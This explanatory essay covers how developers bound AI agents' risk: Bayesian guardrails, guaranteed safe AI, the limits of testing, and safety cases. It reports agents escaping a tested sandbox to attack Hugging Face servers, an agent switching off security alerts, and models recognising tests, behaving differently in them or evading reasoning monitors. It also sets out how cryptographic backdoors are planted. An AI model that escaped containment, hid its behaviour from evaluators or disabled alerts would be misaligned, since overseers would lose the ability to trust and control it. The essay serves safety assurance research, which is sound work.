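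The agent could also learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates, since it gets more work done whenever the guardrail lets an action through. Bengio and colleagues do not have a solution. According to Bengio, David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants a network to produce a proof that no plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm. A simple program could check the proof, so the developer would not have to trust the network's search, but the proof would still depend on the set of hypotheses.

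### If harm is hard to define

In the theorems, harm is a yes-or-no variable, and each hypothesis assigns it a probability. The data has to indicate what counts as harm, though the developer does not have to define it formally. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how the data will do this to future work. Bengio advises against asking people to label examples, since a network could fit the labels without learning the concept. He would instead describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps with the help of a democratic process, and let the hypotheses include different interpretations of that description.

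Observations may not settle which interpretation of harm is right. Suppose one hypothesis takes harm to mean that a file is lost, and another takes it to mean that the log records a lost file. As long as the log is accurate, the two predict the same observations, so their relative probabilities never change. An agent that falsified the log would cause harm under only one of them.

Here the cautious rule has an advantage over an average. If α is low enough, the checker is likely to keep both hypotheses until the log first fails. If falsifying the log also counts as harm under the correct hypothesis, the checker can block the agent's first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the false entry becomes evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

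### If the guardrail blocks everything

Under this kind of caution, harmless actions could look harmful however much data the agent has. For example, the hypothesis "the synchronisation service starts next Monday and copies everything" is simple and fits any record of surviving copies up to Sunday, so the checker can discard it only if its prior was already very low. Bengio and colleagues concede that simple hypotheses like this could cause the problem, and they have no bound on how much useful work it would prevent.

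Michael Cohen, who co-authored the harm bound, had addressed the same difficulty in earlier work with Marcus Hutter. Their 2020 paper *Pessimism about unknown unknowns inspires conservatism* builds caution into the agent, which considers a set of plausible world models and chooses the plan with the best expected reward under the worst of them. The guardrail, by contrast, lets an agent that may not be cautious at all propose actions, and only rejects those whose estimated risk is too high. A developer could therefore add it to an existing agent. Both lines of work use the same bound on how far the posterior can fall, and the rule for selecting hypotheses is a variant of a theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda about agents that learn by imitation.

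The pessimistic agent can also hand control to a mentor, such as a person who knows how to act safely. Cohen and Hutter prove that their idealised agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to make the guardrail less restrictive. If an administrator who knows the backup system deleted one large folder and its backup survived, the posterior probability of heavy sync would fall from 1.5 to 0.15 per cent, and the checker would discard that hypothesis. This relies on the administrator knowing that the deletion is safe, so the guardrail would remain as restrictive as before for actions that nobody understands well enough to demonstrate.

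### The guardrail as a form of guaranteed safe AI

The proposal is one version of guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weakest option | Strongest option | The Bayesian guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | A learned distribution over hypotheses |
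| Safety specification | None | A complete account of what people want in every context | A description of harm, with a distribution over its meanings |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check | An upper bound on the probability of harm |

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider at least level 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a method that converges to the right answer only if it runs forever is at level 6. At level 8, the developer can also tell after a finite time how much the method has left unchecked. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero.

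With exact posteriors, the Bayesian guardrail would be close to level 9, apart from the probability δ that the bound fails. With a neural network instead, it seems closer to level 6, since nobody can say how far the network's estimates are from the true posteriors. The definition of guaranteed safe AI covers both versions, so a developer can learn little from the label alone about how much to rely on the result.

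Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee can allow for errors in the model, in reply to the concern that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an agent that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this is about 90 per cent. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε. Because people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list people's possible responses without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check every one.

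They also argue that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system's knowledge may be in a form that its developers cannot extract or check, and an agent can do serious damage by accident without an accurate model.

### Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI in late 2026

Bengio is working on the guardrail at LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that he launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without trying to achieve anything. LawZero describes its design principle as separating understanding from preferences about how the world should unfold. Without such preferences, a guardrail would have no motive to let a dangerous action through, but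 its estimated posteriors could still be wrong.

The project grew quickly in 2026. In early July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that LawZero had a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that monitors other models and blocks their actions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. In September, the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero now has far more resources than when Bengio and colleagues tested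 their bounds on slot machines, but it still seems to be building the system rather than preparing to release it.

The British programme Safeguarded AI has moved away from its original plan. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, started the programme in 2024 under Dalrymple, with a budget of £59 million. It originally aimed to show that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

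In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved £18 million from this work to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as programme director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

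In practice, this means cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* mentions containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The new plan still includes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but the current projects mostly seek deductive guarantees about particular pieces of software. For the coding agent, such a guarantee would resemble the earlier proof about the gateway program and would not bound the harm the agent might do inside the project folder.

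## When past behaviour stops being evidence of future behaviour

The 10,000 clean tests are equally consistent with a coding agent that keeps behaving well and one that behaves well only until customers start using it. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between the two. A developer who relies on observation instead of proof therefore trades the limits of deduction for those of induction, some of which no amount of evidence can weaken.

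### Hume, Goodman and the no-free-lunch theorems

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no observation of the past logically implies anything about the future. We could add the premise that the future will resemble the past, but our only evidence for it is that it has held so far. This record is evidence about the future only if we already accept the premise.

In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed that someone who assumes the future will resemble the past still has to say in which respect. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. If emeralds stay green, one first examined after that date will be green, but if they stay grue, it will be blue, and the earlier observations fit both predictions.

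Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language we start from. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". "Behaves well until deployed" likewise looks contrived in English, and a prior that favours short descriptions would penalise it. But a neural network that already represents whether it is in a test might need very little extra to make its behaviour depend on this, so the penalty could be small.

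Under Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a formal version of Goodman's riddle, every method of learning from data performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose a deterministic agent faces four tasks, each of which ends either cleanly or in a violation, so there are 16 possible patterns of outcomes. If all 16 are equally likely at the start, then after three clean tasks two equally likely patterns remain, one with a clean fourth task and one with a violation. The chance of a violation on the fourth task is therefore one half. With a longer list of tasks, the chance of a violation on the next task would still be one half after 10,000 clean ones.

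The uniform prior over failure rates gives a very different answer. After 10,000 clean tests, it gives a one in 10,002 chance of a violation on the next task. This prior assumes that tested and untested tasks share a single failure rate, although it may look equally uninformative.

The theorems assume that all patterns are equally likely, which nobody believes, so they do not show that induction fails in practice. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods beat others once problems have more structure, but that structure has to come from outside the test record. They come close to admitting that this is a serious limit when they discuss a person who approves an AI system's decisions based on its explanations, writing that "we bypass deductive limits only to hit the inductive limits". This is hard to reconcile with their view that the inductive limits are much less strict.

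### When the mix of tasks changes

Induction most often goes wrong for a mundane reason, which is that customers' tasks differ from the tests. Statisticians call such a difference distribution shift. In an earlier example, database migrations made up 1 per cent of the tests but 20 per cent of the real tasks. A developer who knows these shares can correct for the difference with the same kind of weights as in importance sampling, which here are 20 for a migration and about 0.8 for any other task. Suppose that the 10,000 tests had produced three violations, one of them in a migration. The raw failure rate would be 3 in 10,000, but the reweighted rate would be

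(20 + 2 × 0.8)/10,000,

or about 22 in 10,000.

Weighting the test results does not help when they contain no violations, because any weight times zero is zero, but the developer can still adjust the upper bound. If no kind of task is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the tests. Here c is 20, which again allows up to 6,000 violations in a million tasks. If the developer instead uses migrations for 2,000 of the 10,000 tests, c falls to 1 and the original bound applies.

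Reweighting corrects only the mix. The agent still has to perform as well on real migrations as on test migrations, and this could change if customers switch to a new type of database. An action's consequences can also change while the request stays the same, for example when a customer installs the kind of synchronisation service described earlier.

Weighting also cannot make up for a kind of task that the tests left out. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a simulated agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. Three possible agents pass every test. The first avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The second steers by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. The third tries to take as few steps as possible and follows a dangerous shortcut whenever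 guardrails are sparse.

A developer who notices that the tests lack layouts without guardrails can add some and expose both dangerous agents. Adding tests may not help if the agent responds to signs that it is being tested, because each new test may contain those signs too.

### Agents that no test separates

Brcic and Yampolskiy treat indistinguishability as a separate class because more data does not help. Evidence ordinarily narrows down the hypotheses, but if two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything an observer can see, even unlimited data cannot distinguish between them.

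Santos-Grueiro, whom Pérez-Acle cites for this kind of limit, applies the idea to tests of AI behaviour. He assumes that an evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions and that an agent's behaviour can depend on cues that are more common in tests than in use. He also assumes two possible agents that act identically in everything the evaluator sees but differently elsewhere. Every test record is then equally probable for both agents, so no rule based on the records can identify the agent more reliably than guessing.

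The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so its relevance depends largely on whether such agents can exist. Santos-Grueiro made one by ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on examples. It complied with its rules when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that such agents are possible, but not that training produces them unintentionally.

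Much simpler programs can defeat a fixed set of tests. One of Pérez-Acle's programs, for example, counts down from a chosen number and then takes the forbidden action. Anyone who reads that program will notice the countdown, but nobody can read the weights of a large network this way.

A developer who takes such an agent seriously at all cannot dismiss it by testing. Suppose a reviewer gives a prior of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the coding agent is always clean in tests and always fails in use. Each clean test has probability 1 under this hypothesis and at most 1 under any other. After n clean tests, the posterior is

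0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × q),

where q is the probability of n clean tests under the reviewer's other hypotheses. Since q is at most 1, the posterior is at least 1 per cent, whatever n is.

If a reviewer assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to an agent that passes every test but fails in use, the posterior after 10,000 clean tests depends on how the reviewer distributes the other 99 per cent. If the reviewer puts it all on "never fails", the posterior stays at exactly 1 per cent. If the reviewer spreads it evenly over all failure rates, the probability of a clean record under that part of the prior is 1/10,001, and the posterior rises to about 99 per cent. The clean record rules out nearly every agent with an ordinary fault, leaving mostly the agent that fails only in use. Few reviewers would accept that conclusion, but they can avoid it only by changing their priors.

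The rule of three's bound of 3 in 10,000 does not contradict this, because it assumes the failure rate is the same in tests and in use. A reviewer with the 1 per cent prior must put the chance of a violation on the first real task at 1 per cent or more. To claim one in a million, the reviewer would have to start with a prior below one in a million for agents of this kind, and the evidence for that prior would have to come from outside the tests. The Bayesian guardrail described earlier similarly depends on priors.

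Santos-Grueiro also proves a more encouraging result, which limits how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and use. If V is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action, and I is the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test, then

V ≤ √(2I).

An agent that cannot tell tests from real tasks at all must behave the same in both. Suppose instead that an agent's cues let it guess correctly 55 per cent of the time, when tests and real tasks are equally common. Then I is about 0.005, and the agent's failure rates in tests and real tasks can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

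This is far too weak for rare failures. To keep the difference below one in a million, the developer would have to make the tests so realistic that the agent guesses correctly at most 50.00005 per cent of the time. Confirming that would take about a trillion observed guesses, and a better guesser might still find cues that this agent missed.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The previous results concern agents that behave identically in every test. Cryptography can make two models practically indistinguishable even though they differ on inputs that anyone can try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the model's answer to any application by altering a few details,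 such as the last digits of the requested amount.

One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The model checks each application for a hidden valid signature and reverses its answer if there is one. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which this model and one without the backdoor give different answers. Seeing some applications that trigger the backdoor does not help the bank construct new ones.

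An inspector with access to the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore show how to plant a backdoor in some simple types of network that is hard to detect even with that access. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. So no efficient inspection can certify that such a network withstands small malicious changes to its inputs, because a network that looks the same might have a backdoor for every input.

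The bank can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them, but this is much harder if the company also chooses the training method. Adding random noise to each application works only if the bank knows how large a change the backdoor needs. Training the model a little further may not help, because backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

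These constructions assume a dishonest supplier with considerable control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who can act only through the labels of training examples cannot hide the rule that triggers the backdoor in the same way. If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the training. Attackers also cannot use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

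Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For an easily learned secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, and for a rule built to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the coding agent's developer has none after 10,000 clean tests.

### How often models recognise a test

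Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that they had trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

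The system cards that developers published with new models in 2026 mostly describe a growing ability to recognise tests. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was also much more aware of tests than its predecessor, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, though how much this affected its results is unclear.

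A model can be aware that it is being tested far more often than it says so. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic also looked for signs of this awareness in the network's internal activity. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that such signs appeared in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Among individual turns of the conversation, 6.5 per cent showed only internal signs, while the model voiced its suspicion in about 1 per cent. Another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always voice its awareness.

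Measurements of evaluation awareness can also conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced its suspicions more often than other recent models by one measure and less often by another. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic seemed confident the lower reading was wrong. Anthropic thought the model's awareness only modestly affected its behaviour. Another forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluator models came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

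Awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. In a test of whether coding agents respect warnings, the models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

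The likely reason is that many models misjudged what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, presumably because it took the genuine warnings for a trick. In another experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

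These results come from only six models, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but they show how easily models can tell the two apart. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Someone who went only by these remarks would guess correctly at least two times in three. A bound of one in a million requires that rate to be no higher than 50.00005 per cent.

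### A sandbox that had passed its tests

A safety measure can also pass its tests and still fail in use. In July 2026 OpenAI gave security tasks to agents based on an unreleased model, in an isolated environment and with the usual safeguards switched off. Citing reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Kang and Kim describe how the agents escaped and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and collecting login credentials. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

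The sandbox's record was evidence about the kinds of attack that the testers had tried. A bound based on it would apply to further attacks drawn from the same distribution, but an agent trying to escape looks for attacks that work. The 700 agents were also not independent trials, because they used the same model in the same environment. If one agent could exploit a weakness, the others probably could too.

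Kang and Kim conclude that no list of passed tests gives any assurance of safety, because they define assurance as something that requires a proof and does not come in degrees. That seems too strict for a developer who has to choose between two unproven sandboxes. If only one has resisted months of skilled attacks, it is surely the better choice, even though its record is not enough to establish a precise failure rate.

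The summer's incidents also changed Anthropic's view of its own models. In May it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "very low". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates it as "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incident disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for the revision, but it shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated when each new model can do things earlier ones could not.

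### Tests drawn from real use

One response is to make the tests more like real tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment among its methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and audits that search for failures. The simulations can use anonymised conversations with real users. Simulated deployment handles ordinary distribution shift, at least while users keep sending similar requests.

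A model may recognise that a simulated environment is a test. OpenAI has warned, according to Infobae, that a model may notice inconsistencies in its tools' simulated responses. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so a developer has to recheck its realism for each new model.

OpenAI has also started to directly track how models' behaviour differs between tests and use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A developer can then use the difference seen in earlier models to correct a new model's test results. That may work for common failures, like those in Hsu and Arnesen's study, where models failed more than half of the test cases overall. But a correction estimated from such frequent failures is of little use for a failure rate of one in a million.

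### Evidence from inside the network

Two agents that behave identically in tests may still differ internally. Suppose a detector of such differences flags 90 per cent of agents that behave well only in tests, and 10 per cent of ordinary agents. If it does not flag the coding agent, a reviewer who started with a 1 per cent probability that the agent behaves well only in tests can lower it to about 0.1 per cent. Ten thousand clean tests could not lower that probability, because both kinds of agent would pass them.

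The detector's two error rates are the weak point. Researchers can measure them on models deliberately trained to misbehave outside tests. They then have to assume, again by induction, that a model which developed the same behaviour by accident would look similar inside.

Anthropic took a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to the results thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than the tests indicate, or that it might use its suspicion of a test as one way to recognise misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of misuse in deployment. thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which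 explanation is right. The suppression also seems to have affected unspoken awareness less than what the model said, so the experiment probably did not show how the model behaves without any awareness of being tested.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than reading its internal activity, but it misses whatever the model leaves unwritten. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Inspecting a model's internals has limits too, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some networks even complete access to the weights does not reveal a deliberately planted backdoor. Nobody has shown that their result extends to language models trained in good faith.

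### Measurement after release

Real use can distinguish between hypotheses that no test can. If the coding agent always fails in real use, its first real task will show this. A less extreme agent might pass every test but violate the specification on one real task in a thousand. If a reviewer assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to this hypothesis and 99 per cent to the agent never failing, 10,000 real tasks without a violation reduce the 1 per cent to less than one in two million.

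The developer can also pick completed tasks at random and check them carefully. The agent cannot respond to the choice, because the developer makes it after the agent has finished. If 10,000 tasks picked at random from a million completed ones contain no violations, the rule of three gives the same bound of about 300 violations in the million, without assuming that real tasks resemble tests.

The bound covers only completed tasks, and any harm in them has already happened. Next month's tasks may differ, and an agent that behaves well only until some later date would look the same as a safe agent in this month's audit.

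A company that tests its own models may also overlook its own mistakes. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described an arrangement for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. An outside team can find flaws in the tests that insiders have missed, but it faces the same difficulty with models that recognise when they are being tested.

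### Release in stages

If some failures will only appear in use, a developer can try to limit the damage from the first ones by expanding use in stages. Suppose the developer starts from a uniform prior over failure rates and, at each stage, lets the agent double the number of tasks it has completed without a violation. After n such tasks, the expected failure rate is about 1/n, so the next n tasks should produce about one violation on average, however large n is. Going directly from 10,000 violation-free tests to a million real tasks would produce about 100 on average. Seven doublings from 10,000 are enough to pass a million, and the developer can stop as soon as something goes wrong.

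Developers already limit access in a similar way. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public with additional safeguards and gave only vetted users direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI uses new models internally before releasing them, and this has exposed failures. Infobae reports that one internal agent switched off security alerts because it misunderstood a user's instruction.

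The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same between stages. An agent that behaves well until it has more permissions or more copies are running passes every earlier stage. Staging also requires someone to notice the first violation and be able to undo it. The number of tasks is a poor guide to how much damage a stage can do, since OpenAI's agents reached another company's servers in July during an internal evaluation.

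## Combining the evidence into a safety argument, and how much is enough

Before releasing the coding agent, the developer has to combine the proof about the gateway program, the 10,000 clean tests, and various judgements about customers and their computers. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Working out how much confidence it justifies is much harder, and neither developers nor regulators have settled how much risk from an advanced AI system is acceptable.

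*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Engineers have since used them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

### A safety case for the coding agent

Suppose the developer plans a first release of only 100 customer tasks and wants to limit the chance that the agent destroys a file outside the project folder. The top claim in the safety case is that this chance is below a set limit. The developer breaks that claim into sub-claims until each of the lowest ones rests directly on evidence.

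| Claim | Support | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: in the first 100 tasks, the chance that the agent destroys an outside file is at most 3 per cent | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | Deductive |
| 1. The agent never deletes a file that is outside the folder | Claims 1a, 1b and 1c | Deductive |
| 1a. In the proof's model, the gateway never deletes an outside file | The checked proof | Deductive, if the checker is sound |
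| 1b. Every deletion goes through the gateway | A review of permissions and many failed attempts to bypass the gateway | Inductive |
| 1c. Customers' file systems behave like the model | Tests with links and backup services | Inductive |
| 2. The agent overwrites an outside file on at most 3 tasks in 10,000 | 10,000 clean tests | Inductive |
| 3. Deleting and overwriting are the only ways to destroy a file | An engineer's analysis of file operations | Inductive |

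If claims 1 and 3 are true, the agent can destroy an outside file only by overwriting it. If claim 2 is also true, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 tasks is at most 100 × 3/10,000, or 3 per cent, whether or not the tasks are independent. This bound follows from the claims by arithmetic, but the evidence for claim 1b only makes that claim plausible, since a hundred failed attempts to bypass the gateway do not prove that the next one will fail.

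A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. For example, a reviewer might notice that the agent could move an outside file into the project folder and delete it there. Moving a file neither deletes nor overwrites it, and the gateway would allow the deletion. The customer would lose the file even though claims 1 and 2 were still true, so claim 3 is false. The developer can repair the case by sending all moves through the gateway too. Another defeater is that the agent may recognise tests and behave better in them. This undermines claim 2, and more tests of the same kind will not remove it.

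*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for finding defeaters. Some defeaters are flaws in the reasoning. For example, an evaluation meant to show that a model lacks an ability might have been designed on the assumption that AI systems lack it, which would make the argument circular. Or a word such as "uplift" might have a stricter meaning in the top claim than in the claims below. Other defeaters concern the people who write the case, who may have stopped looking for evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders search for defeaters too. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found it partly because they were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

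Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. Most argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests have not revealed a problem. The argument for an aircraft engine, by contrast, rests on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of it. A safety case written after the design is finished can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision someone has already made. This objection applies most to claim 2 of the coding agent's case, where the developer tested the agent as it was. It applies less where the case relies on the gateway, because the developer built the gateway so that there would be something it could prove.

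### Whether every step should be deductive

A central rule of the method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby presented in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is that every step above the evidence should be deductive, so that a claim must be true if its sub-claims are. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they argue that if the sub-claims only make a claim likely, the step is either a fallacy or missing a sub-claim, and the gap could hide a safety flaw.

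Claim 2 illustrates this. In the table, the developer infers a failure rate in use directly from clean tests. A stricter version would first state that the failure rate in tests is at most 3 in 10,000, then add that customers' tasks resemble the tests and that the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Claim 2 follows deductively from these three claims. The developer still needs inductive evidence for each added claim, but a reviewer can now see that nothing in the table supports the last one.

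Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much a piece of evidence E really contributes to a claim C. One of the measures they recommend, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The measure is high when the evidence is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. Suppose C is "the agent never overwrites an outside file" and the alternative is that it does so on one task in 1,000. An agent with that failure rate would pass all 10,000 tests about once in 22,000 attempts, so a clean record is strong evidence for C. If the alternative is an agent that behaves well only in tests, the measure is 0, because both kinds of agent would pass.

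They also distinguish what the evidence measures from what the safety argument has to show. In their example, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians during the Second World War where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. Because the sample included only planes that had survived, the figures suggested that a plane could survive many hits to the fuselage but few to the engines. Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes rather than those with more. Similarly, "the agent passed 10,000 tests" describes only how the agent behaved in those tests, and inferring what it will do for customers requires a separate argument.

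Other researchers accept inductive steps in the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows them alongside deductive reasoning, statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation. They think AI makes this necessary. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so nobody can list all the hazards in advance as one might for a braking system. There is often no correct answer to measure against, so developers argue instead that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. And when a company builds on another firm's language model, the supplier may update it, leaving the company with evidence about a model it no longer uses.

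These are good reasons to expect weak evidence, but they do not show that the steps above it must also be inductive. Anyone can make an inductive step deductive by adding the missing assumption as a claim. The more important disagreement is about what happens when nobody can support that claim. In Assurance 2.0, an unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim. With graded confidence, the coding agent's case would only receive a lower score, and the developer might release the agent anyway.

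As an exception, Assurance 2.0 lets the developer accept an unresolved defeater as a residual doubt if it poses little risk. Barrett and colleagues found this hard to apply to AI when they studied a published template for arguing that a model cannot help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, the developer has to assess the risk of missing an attack, but nobody can estimate that risk for an attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such a safety case should put more weight on society's ability to withstand the attack.

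### Attempts to calculate confidence

Counting defeaters, the objections to a safety case, is the simplest way to put a number on the case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to report the resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 4 out of 5. The count gives every defeater equal weight, regardless of how much it should affect confidence. For the coding agent, four resolved defeaters about file names would count for more than one unresolved defeater about behaviour in tests. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether resolving a defeater should make anyone more confident than they were before someone raised it.

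In early versions of Assurance 2.0, assessors estimated the probability that each of the lowest claims was true, then used these estimates to calculate confidence in the claims above. If a claim needs all its sub-claims to be true and they are independent, assessors can multiply their probabilities. If the sub-claims may depend on one another, assessors can instead add up the doubts, meaning the probabilities that each sub-claim is false. For three sub-claims at 99 per cent, the doubts add up to 3 per cent, so the claim above them has a probability of at least 97 per cent.

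Barrett and colleagues tried both calculations on a small part of the cyberattack case, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave its three sub-claims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent. Multiplying these gives 43 per cent, before accounting for doubt about whether the sub-claims are sufficient. The cautious method adds the doubts instead. Doubts about the three sub-claims total 70 per cent, and including the doubt about sufficiency brought the total above 100 per cent, so they could not guarantee any confidence in the claim with this method.

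This part of the case has seven components, counting the assumptions behind each step. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. A case with 100 independent components would need about 99.95 per cent in each. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgements about the future. They used large language models in place of a panel of human experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. The estimates can still be wrong, particularly if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

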